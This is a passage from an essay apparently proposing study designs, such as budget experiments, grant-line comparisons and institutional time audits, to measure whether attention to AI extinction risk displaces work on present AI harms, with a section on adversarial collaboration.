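The displacement rate is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, for AI ethics and 0.56 for other research. The researchers would also have to trace the people hired with the grants. The loss to ethics is larger than the table shows if a grant winner hires a doctoral student who would otherwise have studied biased hiring software, but not if the student would otherwise have gone to work for a bank.

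This comparison would tend to underestimate the effect of the funding call as a whole. Some applicants who narrowly missed a grant will have already moved into safety to write their proposals, or will find the money elsewhere, which makes them more like the winners. The comparison also measures the effect of funding rather than that of media coverage, and it leaves out everyone who never applied.

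Programme officers might raise the scores of proposals they favour to get them over the funding line, so the researchers should check for an unusual number of scores of 71. A funder could avoid this problem by drawing lots among proposals that its reviewers rated about equally. The study would still need several funding calls, because with 60 people on each side of the line it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

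### Hours and budgets inside institutions

The last study would measure displacement in how people with power over present harms use their resources, which is where critics such as Buolamwini said it occurs. A team would obtain time sheets, calendars and budgets from regulators and foundations, covering at least a year before and two years after they took on work related to extinction. For each new task, the team would find out who did it, what that person had been doing before and whether anyone took over the old work.

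Suppose a state agency begins to spend 400 hours a month on catastrophic risk from AI. New employees supply 250 of those hours, staff who used to investigate discrimination by software supply 60, and staff who used to investigate data theft supply 90. If nobody replaces those staff, the displacement rate is 0.15 for present AI harms and 0.23 for data theft. Even the 250 hours from new employees may displace other work, because the legislature might otherwise have paid for 250 hours of something else. To find out, the team would need to trace the funding back to the budget committee.

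Time sheets also can't show what the agency would have done without the new work. It might have cut its discrimination team anyway. A comparison with agencies in other states would help, especially if a law gave one agency new duties on catastrophic risk and left the others' duties unchanged. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act may allow such comparisons, although states that pass these laws probably differ from states that don't.

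The team would also need minutes and rejected proposals from foundations, and these would be hard to get. A foundation that had quietly dropped its work on discrimination would have little reason to open its files, so the study could end up with the foundations where displacement was smallest. Foundations might agree more readily if an outside team promised to publish only combined figures.

### Problems common to the designs

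A confounder such as a new AI product would not bias the budget experiment, because participants are randomly assigned what to read. It would bias the grant study little, because winners and losers experience the same product launches. It could badly bias the study of institutions, since the same new chatbot may lead a regulator both to start working on catastrophic risk and to hire more fraud investigators. In the study of buried warnings, researchers should exclude AI stories when measuring how busy the news is.

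Definitions of safety and ethics vary enough that they can make one field appear to displace the other when it hasn't. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted every paper in the proceedings of two ethics conferences as ethics, and collected safety papers largely from particular laboratories and researchers. Silva and Oduro classified papers by their content and found 63 safety papers at ethics conferences. They also found that the share of ethics papers appearing at ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. Someone who tracked researchers only through ethics conferences would wrongly conclude that a researcher had left the field if she started publishing her work on fairness at a larger conference instead.

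Relabelling is just as easy inside an institution. An employee who tests chatbots for their effects on children may start to call this safety work if safety attracts more funding. Coders should classify a description of each task without knowing its date, and be able to mark it as both safety and ethics. The team should report its results under both a broad definition and a narrow one. If displacement appears under only one of them, the finding mostly reflects how the work is labelled.

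Each study also needs at least one outcome unrelated to AI. In the invented figures for grant winners, AI ethics loses 0.2 years and other research loses 0.5, so a study that tracked only ethics would miss most of the loss.

The effect may change over time, so the studies should measure it more than once. Participants in the budget experiment could divide a second budget a month later, when the article's influence has had time to fade. But none of these studies would last long enough to detect effects that take years to appear. For example, a doctoral student who chooses safety in 2026 might otherwise have become an ethics professor in 2034.

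### When there is no untouched group

An experiment normally relies on a control group that the treatment doesn't reach. When what happens to one group affects another, statisticians call it interference. In slides about the media experiment, King (2019) lists this as one reason the effects of news are so hard to study, because a single intervention "may affect all potential subjects".

Interference can hide displacement or exaggerate it. Suppose warnings of extinction lead California's legislators to hold ten fewer hearings on deepfakes. If New York's legislators copy them and also drop ten, a comparison of the two states shows no effect, even though 20 hearings have disappeared. But if campaigners against deepfakes shift their efforts from California to New York, which then holds five extra hearings, the comparison shows a loss of 15 when the two states together have lost only five.

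The same thing could happen among researchers. When the winner of a safety grant abandons a project on biased software, someone who narrowly missed the grant may take it over. Comparing the two researchers would then count the project twice, once as the winner's loss and once as the other person's gain, even though the project still gets done.

The budget experiment largely avoids this problem, because its online participants are strangers who rarely discuss their answers. But before they read the article, nearly all of them will have heard that AI might kill everyone, so the experiment can measure the effect of one more warning but not the effect of living in a society where such warnings are common.

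Randomizing dates, as King and colleagues did, partly solves this problem. They compared the whole country in some weeks with the whole country in others, so it didn't matter if the news spread from person to person. But this works only if the effect fades before the comparison week begins, so the design handles delayed effects badly.

Researchers could also vary how many people a campaign reaches, for example by showing advertisements about extinction to 10% of adults in some towns and 80% in others. They would then compare the people in each group of towns who saw no advertisements. If those people care less about deepfakes in the towns where most adults saw the advertisements, the effect has spread through conversation or local news. This method can't measure effects on the United States Congress or the world press, because neither has a comparison group. Any estimate of the effect of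 a surge of attention as large as that of September 2026 will therefore depend partly on assumptions about what would otherwise have happened.

### Getting opponents to make predictions

People who disagree about displacement could run the studies together, an arrangement known as adversarial collaboration. They would design the tests jointly and sign a list of predictions before collecting any data:

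| Study | Crowding out | Independence | Crowding in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with a fixed total | Reading about extinction reduces the amount for present harms | The added money comes from causes outside AI | Present harms gain too, at the expense of causes outside AI |
| Budget with an adjustable total | Present harms lose money although people could have enlarged the total | Existential risk gains and present harms stay the same | People enlarge the total and give more to present harms |
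| Buried warnings | Present harms get more coverage, hearings and bills after a buried warning than after a prominent one | They get about the same | They get less after a buried warning |
| Researchers near a funding line | Winners do less work on ethics than those who narrowly missed | Both do about the same | Winners do more, perhaps with staff the grant pays for |
| Hours and budgets | Work on present harms shrinks compared with similar institutions | New staff or unrelated programmes supply the time | Work on present harms grows compared with similar institutions |

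"The same" in this table means within the margin both sides have agreed on. The predictions for buried warnings apply after correcting for busy news.

Bowes and colleagues (2025) tested three rival hypotheses in this way in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right*. In two preregistered studies with 6,181 Americans, they examined whether conservatives, people at both political extremes or neither group are especially reluctant to change their beliefs in response to evidence. Their answer depended on the question, and the same could easily be true of displacement.

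Adversarial collaborations seldom produce a clear winner. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, especially at the start, but thought the results were better. They rarely abandoned their original theories, though many came to a more detailed view of when each side was right. All 13 projects had finished or nearly finished, and nobody who had given up on one replied, so the typical experience may be worse. One participant's team avoided conflict by leaving the analysis to a neutral colleague, which would be wise here too.

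Attempts to settle the size of the AI risk have brought opponents little closer. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration between 11 people concerned about existential catastrophe from AI and 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks in 2023, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that might bring their views closer, but one of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier tournament in which specialists and experienced forecasters argued for four months and neither side materially changed the other's views.

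A collaboration on displacement has better prospects, because its results would arrive within a few years instead of in 2100. The participants also wouldn't need to agree about the risk of extinction. Someone who puts it at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.12% can both predict how a grant officer will divide $100 after reading an article, then check their predictions against the actual split.

The opponents may agree only on tests that neither side cares much about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which came out of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that designing experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can push researchers towards peripheral questions. Gebru, for example, accuses companies of using talk of extinction to escape liability. She could accept that such talk doesn't change how members of the public divide a budget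 and still stand by the whole accusation. Each participant should therefore say in advance how confident they are in each prediction and which part of their view they would abandon if it failed. Someone who had expected crowding out everywhere might then have to concede that it doesn't happen among newspaper readers, while still arguing that it happens at foundations.
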